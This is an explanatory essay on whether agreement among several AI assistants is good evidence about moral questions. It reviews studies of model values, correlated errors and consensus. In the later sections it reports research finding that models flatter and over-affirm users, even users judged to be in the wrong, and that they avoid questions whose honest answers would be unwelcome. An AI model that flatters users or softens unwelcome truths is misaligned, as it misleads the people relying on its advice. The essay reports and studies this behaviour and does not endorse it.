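Companies also deliberately decide how their assistants should treat questions like Mara's. OpenAI publishes its norms in the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

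Two of these seem to favor leaving Mara's priorities alone. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes faithfulness as helping people pursue what matters to them, and supporting human agency as strengthening their ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. What matters to Mara is her family. But care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and people in a famine are arguably affected by where she sends her money. An assistant could therefore follow the Spec conscientiously and advise her either way. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related complaint that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

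Anthropic's constitution has a similar role in training Claude, but it starts from the character the company wants Claude to have, whereas OpenAI starts from faithfulness to people's intentions. An assistant that mainly tries to serve Mara's intentions would ask what she hopes to achieve with her money, while one with a character of its own might bring up the famine because a good person would. If both recommended the change despite this difference, their agreement would be somewhat stronger evidence of moral improvement.

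However, the companies' methods seem to be growing more alike. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, compares OpenAI's approach to Anthropic's use of written principles. It adds that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and that the company is looking for training methods to help models internalize its principles. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in philosophy to the old one, so the revision may have changed how OpenAI explains its norms more than the norms themselves. Both companies publish these documents, so competitors and their models can read them.

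Shared norms could also produce a less obvious kind of agreement. If every company trained its assistants to respect users' choices, all five might decline to tell Mara that she should change. She could easily take this as a sign that her values were fine, when it would only show that the companies had the same policy about giving advice. If all five recommended a change despite this training, their recommendation would be stronger evidence.

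### Companies in the same position

Companies that never copied each other might still train their assistants to give similar advice. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the leading American developers recruit from the same pool of researchers, compete for the same customers and are subject to many of the same laws.

Similar incentives may lead companies to disclose similar amounts of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for their openness about how they build their models and what happens after release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from an excellent one. The practices of Anthropic and OpenAI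 were also highly correlated, as were those of Amazon and Google.

Similar incentives may shape moral advice, though it is very different from openness. A company with a vast number of users has good reason to avoid answers that upset many of them. Few people would be offended by a suggestion to think a little more about strangers, so this may be the safest advice to give Mara, whether or not it is right. Training on people's preferences could add to the effect. If raters like advice that sounds generous, every company that trains on such ratings will tend to get more of it.

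A mixed panel of American and Chinese assistants has an advantage here. Their developers work under different governments and serve largely different customers, so these pressures should be less alike.

### What outsiders cannot check

Mara could judge the five answers much better if she knew what each assistant had learned from, but the companies mostly don't disclose it. The average transparency score in the 2025 index was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, but the makers of the best-known assistants scored much lower. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and xAI, which makes Grok, scored 14.

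For the index, companies are asked to name their main sources for each kind of data, including data written by other models. Full answers would let an outsider begin to work out how much two assistants have in common. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests researchers use to evaluate its models. This makes competence harder to judge as well, since a model may do well on a set of moral dilemmas because it has seen them in training.

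Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that such rules will not make companies accountable as long as the practices, standards and reasons behind the data stay hidden. A summary might tell Mara that two companies both used web pages and artificial text. She would also need to know which pages they kept, which model wrote the artificial text, and who decided that an answer about family was good enough to imitate.

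Models that anyone can download are not necessarily more transparent about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines 16 notable open releases and finds that none includes the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. It also mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that released a national model with its data and training code. Anyone can search that data for material about family and strangers, but they could compare it with the data behind Mara's five assistants only if those assistants' developers also released their training data.

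## How alike language models are in their values

Outsiders can't inspect most of the data behind AI advisors, but they can ask many models the same questions and compare the answers. The published comparisons seem to contradict each other. In one, ten models have almost identical values, and in another, leading models differ on most of the questions. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted.

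### Ten models and ten values

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found the closest match. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people seek advice about work, money, education, relationships or everyday ethics. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human motives into ten basic values, including benevolence, security, achievement, power and tradition. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each value. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions, each with four options representing different values.

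In one post, a mother is upset that her three-year-old's father is taking him to a new partner's house without discussing it with her first. She can insist on having a say in all such plans, propose a meeting to go over what the parents had agreed, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, or remind the father of their family's traditions.

Five American and five Chinese models answered the questions, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each of ten values. The correlation between these totals was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, whether or not they came from the same country. A correlation of 1 means that the totals rise and fall together perfectly. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, correlations between pairs of people ranged from -0.79 to 0.98.

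Two models whose totals correlate at 0.99 may give the same advice in fewer than 99% of cases. If two assistants each side with strangers in 60 cases out of 100, their totals are identical, but they could disagree about as many as 80 cases. The models' totals were also close within each of the five areas of life, so the models probably don't differ that much, but they could still differ on individual posts. A correlation also doesn't measure how strongly each model favors some choices over others. Two models would correlate perfectly even if one departed from an even spread of choices twice as far as the other, in the same directions.

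Mara also cannot use 0.99 in the formula for the effective number of advisors, because the formula requires the correlation between advisors in whether they answer the same questions correctly. Using 0.99 would reduce her five assistants to 1.01 advisors, which this experiment does not justify.

The options may have made agreement easy. Two models wrote all of them, and an action that expresses power or tradition may often be poor advice. In the example above, proposing a meeting is the obvious choice. If many of the questions were like this, anyone with common sense would end up with similar totals. Huang and colleagues found that four of the models had no systematic preference for either writer's options, and that experts could match actions to the intended values 91% of the time. But neither finding shows that the four options were equally reasonable.

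The average person's totals also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model's, so the models were about as similar to the average person as to one another. The questions may have steered everyone towards the same values, or the models may have learned the average person's priorities from human writing. In the second case, asking five assistants would give roughly the average person's opinion each time.

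Individual people differed from one another much more than models did, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Each person answered just over 100 questions, and each value appeared in only about 43 of them, while most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five different wordings. Chance therefore affected the people's totals much more. When a question came up twice, people chose the same option only 69% of the time.

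Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire, in which they rated how well 40 short descriptions of a person fitted them. Here the models were a little less alike. Gemini's average correlation with the others was 0.70, though all the remaining pairs were above 0.85. A model's questionnaire scores predicted its choices poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. A researcher who only asks models to describe their values may therefore learn little about the advice they give.

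On the questionnaire, the models consistently gave high scores to self-direction, universalism and benevolence. In Schwartz's theory, benevolence is concern for the people close to you, and universalism is concern for everyone. Mara wants to know how to weigh one against the other, and two models that rate both highly could still give her opposite advice.

### Preferences that converge as models grow

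Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied trade-offs more directly. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because the order can affect a model's choice.

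They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers representing how much a model favors each outcome, that would reproduce these choices. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a language model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model will choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If the means are equal, its choice is a coin toss. Such a fit works well only if the preferences are coherent. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no consistent ranking to find. These cycles became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1% of the cases sampled from the largest.

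Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' fitted utilities and found that more capable models resembled each other more, including across model families. In a separate test with 150 US policy proposals, most of the models also clustered closely.

Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that overlapping pretraining data causes the convergence, but they do not test this. Noise could also explain some of it. Small models choose less consistently, so their fitted utilities are noisier, and two noisy lists will not match closely even if the underlying preferences do. Some of the apparent convergence could therefore come from larger models' utilities being less noisy. Post-training could also contribute, since training on example answers can quickly change a model's positions. More capable models may also be getting closer to the truth, but measuring their similarity cannot show whether they are.

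Later work supports the broad rankings but casts doubt on the details. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between outcomes when asked directly and when writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within categories changed. Exchange rates, meaning how many of one outcome a model treats as worth one of another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

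Mara's question is about the exchange rate between a relative's welfare and a stranger's. Suppose an assistant treats the welfare of one cousin as worth that of ten strangers when she asks plainly. If she instead asked for help with an essay on the subject, a change of the typical size would raise that number to about 25 or lower it to 4. The assistant might tell her in every context that strangers matter, without having a stable view of how much.

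Changes of context can also push different models in the same direction. Trhlik and colleagues asked the five models to compare countries on traits such as having cooler people or a more interesting culture. Compared with its usual preferences, every model favored poorer countries more when writing a video script and richer countries more when answering the question alone. So if Mara gives all five assistants the same prompt, its format could be another common cause of their agreement.

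Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested what 20 models from ten companies would choose to work on. The models had to carry out the tasks they picked, or at least begin them. Their rankings of ten types of question were fairly similar, with a median correlation of about 0.79. Their rankings of professional tasks from different industries were less similar, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models had almost nothing in common. Models tended to resemble others of similar strength.

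A preference for explaining concepts over discussing real estate has no bearing on what Mara should value. But all 20 models also tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgment or whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this reluctance affects how models answer when they can't choose the question. If it does, Mara's five assistants might all soften the same unwelcome message.

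### Growth, care and the flattening of cultures

Models may also share a preference about close relationships. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit forums: one about careers, one about friendship, and two where people ask men or women for advice. Each dilemma had two options, and GPT-4o named the main value behind each. The researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini then each chose between the options.

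For every pair of values, Chen and colleagues calculated how often a model chose one over the other when they conflicted. A value's overall score was its average win rate against the other three. "Benevolence and connection" came last for all three models, and "exploration and growth" scored significantly higher than it overall. Chen and colleagues worry that such advice could make people's values more alike, though whether it does is a separate question.

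This category includes loyalty and commitment to the people one is close to, so it covers much of what Mara cares about. Models with these preferences might advise her to give her relatives less weight so that she could pursue her own growth, which would not help strangers. If several assistants told her to spend less on her cousins, she should check whether they also agreed on where the money should go.

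Chen and colleagues did not record how people would have chosen, so they cannot show that models give connection less weight than people do. People often ask strangers online about a friendship when it is going badly, and in many such cases leaving may be the best advice. The result also seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, in which models rated benevolence highly. The conflict may not be serious, because the two studies define benevolence differently and the models' questionnaire scores predicted their choices poorly.

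Models can also make different cultures look more alike than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) compared models with international surveys on issues such as divorce and euthanasia. They measured the probability a model assigned to a sentence like "In the United States abortion is always justifiable", compared with the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". The variance of the moral scores, on a scale from -1 to 1, was 0.075 in the World Values Survey, which covered 55 countries, and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models.

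However, these models were tiny and mostly old. The largest was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Every model also leaned towards calling the acts justifiable, while people in the survey leaned towards calling them unjustifiable. The models may have shown little difference between countries because they contained little information about any of them.

Evidence from more capable models supports the same conclusion. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that people and models draw from stories in several languages. On average, people's answers were closer to those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 than to one another's. But all the models' morals varied less across languages than people's did. The models overused widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and underused contested ones such as power and hedonism. Readers still preferred the models' morals to human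 ones in every comparison, so training on people's preferences could reinforce the similarity.

### Trade-offs that divide models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for disagreement among language models. They randomly paired 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had models write requests that would force an assistant to choose between the two values in a pair. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied in their own words. An automated procedure scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value.

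Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000, almost a quarter, divided most of the models. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and disagreement in any one pair was enough for a scenario to count toward the first figure, which makes that figure less striking. Zhang and colleagues also designed the requests to be difficult, and added versions in which the user already strongly favored one side, so we can't infer how often models would disagree about ordinary requests.

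Many of the scenarios are about what an assistant should be willing to do, such as writing a story that makes shoplifting look exciting. Models can disagree about that and still agree about what a person should value. Other scenarios are closer to Mara's question, and even models from the same company can offer different views on them. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model emphasized social equity and another emphasized the market, although OpenAI had trained both to follow the same Model Spec.

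The values that models express do differ by company, however. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. The models showed no such clear difference by company on social equity and justice, which is probably the category closest to Mara's question.

These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues counted the values that set each model's reply apart from the others, which shows differences that are easily lost in totals over thousands of questions. Their models could also write freely, whereas Huang and colleagues' models had to choose from four prepared actions. People who ask for advice usually get an open-ended reply, so the test by Zhang and colleagues is more realistic in this respect, though their scenarios are less typical.

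### One model in several languages

A single model's moral judgments can also vary by language. Farid and colleagues questioned 13 open models in six languages and scored how closely their verdicts matched those of native speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The researchers had collected these dilemmas separately in each language, so translation cannot explain the gap.

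The models matched local judgments worst in Hindi, so their different verdicts in that language are not an encouraging sign that they have taken on the moral views of Hindi speakers. The poor match may reflect weak competence more than a different moral outlook, since a model that gave the same verdict every time would score about 0.33 if the right answers were evenly divided. Farid and colleagues found only sparse and inconsistent links between the models' verdicts and the values of the corresponding communities.

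Huang and colleagues found much more stability when they gave their ten models the values questionnaire in Chinese. Each model's Chinese scores correlated with its English scores at 0.95 or higher. The researchers tested larger commercial models as well as open ones, so the two results are not directly comparable. A model could also describe its values the same way in every language and still apply them differently to particular cases. If Mara speaks two languages, she could ask her question in both. If the answer changed, she would know that the advice depends on something other than her situation.

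### The same verdict for different reasons

Even when models agree with people about a case, they may be responding to different features of it. Machidon and colleagues found that three leading models usually reached the same verdict as the majority of human annotators but chose different principles to support it. For questions about duties and excuses, people picked promise-keeping most often, in 27% of their choices. Models picked it much less often and relied more on harm, respect and justice.

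Models also tended to judge the whole situation where people judged a particular duty. Asked why an excuse failed, people most often said it was irrelevant to the duty (38% of the time), while the leading models most often said it was morally wrong (57%). In another item, someone who sold a customer a nice truck expects the customer to recommend them to others. All the human annotators thought this reasonable, but the leading models did not.

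This divergence is mainly between models and people, since the models agreed with each other more than the people did. The five annotators in the study by Machidon and colleagues had broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so a more varied group would probably have disagreed more.

The neglect of promises could be serious for Mara, because her obligations to her relatives may depend on what she has told them, what they have done for her and what they now expect. If all five assistants notice the harm of a famine more readily than a commitment to a brother, they could agree for reasons that leave out much of what matters in her case. People who had been in her position might notice the omission at once.

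### Agreement on direction, disagreement on degree

Models also agree more on easy classic dilemmas, where one answer clearly does less harm, than on hard ones, where they have to weigh one person's claims against another's. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, all eight models approved of a man who stole a drug to save his wife. He could not afford the drug and had run out of legal options, the seller was charging an extreme markup, and the drug was certain to work. The models disagreed about which of nine passengers to leave behind when a lifeboat could save only eight. Four chose an artist, three an elderly grandmother and one a sailor.

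Language models are also more alike in how they rank values than in how much weight they give each one. All eight ranked care and fairness above loyalty. But Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that loyalty was one of the main things models differed on. Kirgis had models from six companies rate 116 moral violations from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). One violation was an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company had done. On average, the models rated disloyalty less severely than a representative sample of Americans did, and the gap was larger than for any other kind of violation. OpenAI's models gave disloyalty especially low ratings, while the ratings from Meta's, DeepSeek's and xAI's models were closer to the Americans' ratings overall.

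Among each company's models, the more capable ones generally differed more from the human ratings, giving more weight to care and fairness and less to loyalty and authority. If this trend has continued, Mara's assistants would be more inclined than most people to question her priorities. But the study cannot show which stage of training is responsible. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train for, though that conflict would have little to do with sending money to a cousin.

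Overall, the evidence suggests that models agree on broad rankings of values and on cases with one clearly less harmful answer. They disagree more about how much weight each value should have, about particular conflicts between two respectable values, and when the same case is posed in another language. Almost any model will probably tell Mara that strangers matter, but models differ on questions like how much strangers should count against her own family, as they did in the questionnaire on impartial helping.

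The five assistants could still all advise Mara to change in the same direction, because she starts from an extreme position. Suppose they would count a stranger's welfare as worth 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% of a relative's, while she counts it as worth 2%. All five would tell her to give strangers more weight, even though the most impartial assistant gives them nine times as much weight as the least impartial. Their agreement would then owe more to her starting position than to any similarity between them. She could find out how far apart they are by asking each one how much weight it would give strangers.

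## When models are wrong together

Advisors can be very alike and still deserve trust. Two good thermometers in the same room show nearly the same temperature, and if Mara's five assistants were always right about values, they would always agree. So the similarity of language models does not by itself discredit their agreement. The value of their agreement as evidence depends on how they behave when they are wrong. When one assistant makes a mistake, the other four will often contradict it if their errors are independent, but will often repeat it if their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same way.

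Nobody has an answer key for Mara's question, so most of the evidence comes from exams, forecasts and other tasks where researchers can check the answers.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. For each pair, they looked only at the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They left out the questions both got right because any two accurate models will agree on those.

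On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

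Comparing models with random picking is a weak test, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would often fall for the same trick question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair on a scale where 0 means that the two share wrong answers only as often as chance predicts, and 1 is the most they could share. Pairs averaged about 0.14. This excess is much smaller than Kim and colleagues' figures suggest, but even the pairs whose writing differed most averaged 0.086.

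Consulting assistants from several companies gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. On Helm, two models from the same company matched only 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covers open models, sharing a company added 7 points and the same rise in accuracy added 5. So if Mara picks the best assistant from each of five companies, their mistakes may be more alike than those of less accurate assistants.

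Errors in the answer key could explain part of this trend, which would make it less worrying. When the key is wrong, good models will give the same true answer, and researchers will count it as a shared mistake. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found something similar with estimation problems, where implausible reference answers caused part of the apparent correlation between models. Moral tests that use popular opinion as the key have the same weakness.

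Kim and colleagues also tested a more subjective task, which is closer to moral advice. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers measured how far each rating differed from their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers then simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got none.

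Mara might ask a second assistant to check the first one's advice. Kim and colleagues studied a similar arrangement, using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Weaker models scored too high because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. Stronger models scored too low because they lost marks on questions that they got right and the grading model got wrong.

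### How many opinions nine models provide

The variance formula introduced earlier converts error correlations into an effective number of advisors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this for nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones on this task, and to between 2.0 and 2.5 across all four tasks in the paper. A panel of five, like Mara's, was equivalent to just under two.

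The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. On the other three tasks, the majority did worse than the best model alone. This doesn't help Mara much, since she doesn't know which of her assistants is best, but it shows how little the other models add to the best one.

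The effective number can misstate how much a unanimous verdict is worth, but we can check it against Kohli's counts. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9%. Independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. If the three answers were equally common and errors were split evenly between the two wrong ones, two independent models of average accuracy would be wrong about 10% of the time when they agreed. By this rough calculation, unanimity among the nine models provided about as much evidence as agreement between two independent models.

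Models from different companies again made similar mistakes. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60, followed by GPT-4o and Claude with 0.59. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number fell to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

The answer key was set by popular vote, so some of these shared errors may not have been errors. But one of the four tasks had fixed right answers, and the effective number of independent judges on that task was 2.0, the lowest of all. People also share mistakes, though fewer. Kohli estimates that groups of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

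Forecasting avoids the problem of a doubtful answer key, because events settle the outcome. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

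These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. It is more telling that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared error.

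Spiro suspects that the models inherited their biases from people. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' errors varied across subjects such as technology and health in a pattern similar to the models', with a correlation of 0.87, though that figure is based on only five categories. If Spiro is right, a friend who has read the same newspapers the models were trained on would not be a fully independent check on them either.

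Mara would gain even less by asking one assistant repeatedly. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave estimation problems to teams of up to 30 copies of the same small open model. About 87% of the squared error was common to all the copies, so averaging their answers reduced the error by only about 6%. Mixing model families helped on these problems, and a team of five different models beat each of its members, but mixed teams did not beat their strongest member on exam questions. If Mara wants to know how much weight to give strangers, which is a question of degree, averaging answers from five different assistants might therefore help her more than averaging repeated answers from one.

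### Shared leanings in moral advice

Researchers can catch some errors in moral advice without knowing which advice is right. One way is to ask the same question in two forms and check whether the answers are consistent. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to realistic dilemmas with people's. In the first of four experiments, the researchers gave four models and 285 Americans 22 dilemmas, including whether to report wrongdoing at work and whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

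404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or carrying on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Omission bias is a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action, and the models showed it far more strongly than people did.

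The models also tended to answer "no". Suppose a user is on an important call when their roommate needs help. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, reversing the question this way changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

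The two biases are errors by different standards. Answering "no" to both questions is inconsistent because the user has to do one or the other, and almost any moral view would count it as a mistake. Omission bias is more debatable, since many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it and could defend some preference for inaction. The bias is clearly an error only if outcomes alone matter, or if an advisor should be no more cautious than ordinary people.

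Omission bias cannot explain why Mara's assistants agree, because they are telling her to change. If anything, their advice is more impressive because it goes against that bias. The lean towards "no" might explain their agreement, though. If she asked all five whether it was all right to keep putting her relatives first, they could have said "no" because of how she phrased the question. She would learn more if they also said "yes" when she asked whether she should give strangers more weight.

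In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version post-trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. So the chatbot post-training seems to have introduced the biases, or at least amplified them. The comparison covers one model family, but other companies train their chatbots in similar ways and their models showed the biases too, so post-training is a plausible common cause.

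Other studies suggest caution about the details. *OMIT the Action* (2026) points out that the evidence for omission bias came from only 13 pairs of scenarios and a few model families. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices can change when researchers merely relabel the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Separate evidence supports the lean towards "no", at least in older models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that replacing neutral labels with "yes" and "no" in English questions increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

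Some of the lean in the Reddit dilemmas may have been sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and approve of what they do. A model that answers "no" to both "Am I wrong to do this?" and "Am I wrong not to?" reassures the user each time. Researchers have found this tendency, too, in every model they tested.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and the makers of Qwen. On about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, human advisors endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average. That figure appears to be in percentage points, which would put their rate at about 87%. Every model affirmed users more than people did, according to Stanford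 University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

The human advisors may have been too harsh, so the models' higher approval does not by itself show that the models were wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore also used 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum in which the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases, so judged by the community's verdicts, they were wrong slightly more often than random guessing would be. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms and do not define ideal behavior.

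This limits what a user can learn from an assistant's approval. Even if the models affirmed every user who was in the right, they would also affirm 51% of those in the wrong, so the likelihood ratio of one model's approval would be at most 1/0.51, or 1.96. Approval from all 11 might add little if they tend to wrongly affirm the same users. Criticism is more informative. If the models criticize 49% of users who are in the wrong and, say, 13% of those in the right, the likelihood ratio of one model's criticism is 0.49/0.13, or about 3.8.

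Mara's assistants are criticizing her priorities. Sycophantic models would be less likely to do this unless her description hinted that she wanted to change. If she writes that she has finally stopped paying for her brother's car and feels much freer, all five may congratulate her only because she sounds pleased.

Companies also have a reason to leave this leaning in place. In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made participants more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic models more and rated their answers higher. Any company that trains on such ratings will push its models in the same direction, even if it never copies a competitor. The models tested are now old, and Anthropic reports that its later models flatter users less, so the size of the effect has probably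 changed.

### Where consensus picks out the right answer

In some subjects, agreement among models is excellent evidence that they are right. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each attempt a set of math problems once, without seeing the others' work. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, all four gave the same answer 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those shared answers were correct. On 60 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, they disagreed much more often, but every unanimous answer was correct.

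Consensus among different models was also more accurate than repeated answers from one model. On the 2024 AIME problems, the most common of 32 answers from a single model was right 43% of the time, compared with 70% for the most common answer from the four different models. When Liu used agreement to choose among 12 proposed solutions, agreement did at least as well as four systems that other researchers had trained to recognize correct reasoning. In programming, when all the models' programs behaved the same way, they passed 95% of held-out tests, compared with 53% when the programs behaved differently.

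The models in the two studies were about equally likely to fail together, although these results seem to conflict with Kohli's. The correlation between errors of models from different families was 0.47 in Liu's experiments and 0.39 in Kohli's main task. The models tended to fail on the same hard problems, but the studies differed in the answers the models gave when they failed. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so two models that are both wrong will seldom arrive at the same number, and only the right answer gets several votes.

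Agreement was much less reliable on multiple-choice tests. Unanimous answers were right 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Liu found that in the unanimous mistakes on GPQA, the models had all applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks usually use. Liu attributes the unanimous mistakes on MMLU-Pro to the format, since models choosing from a list will more often pick the same wrong answer. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because GPQA offers fewer options per question and had fewer unanimous mistakes. The models also scored much lower on both tests than models of this strength usually do, so something in the experiment may have held them back, and the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

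A shared rule of thumb might mislead Mara. If every assistant has learned that generous advice is the safe default, all five will give it to her, and she won't be able to tell from their answers that they applied the default without weighing her case.

### One way to be wrong

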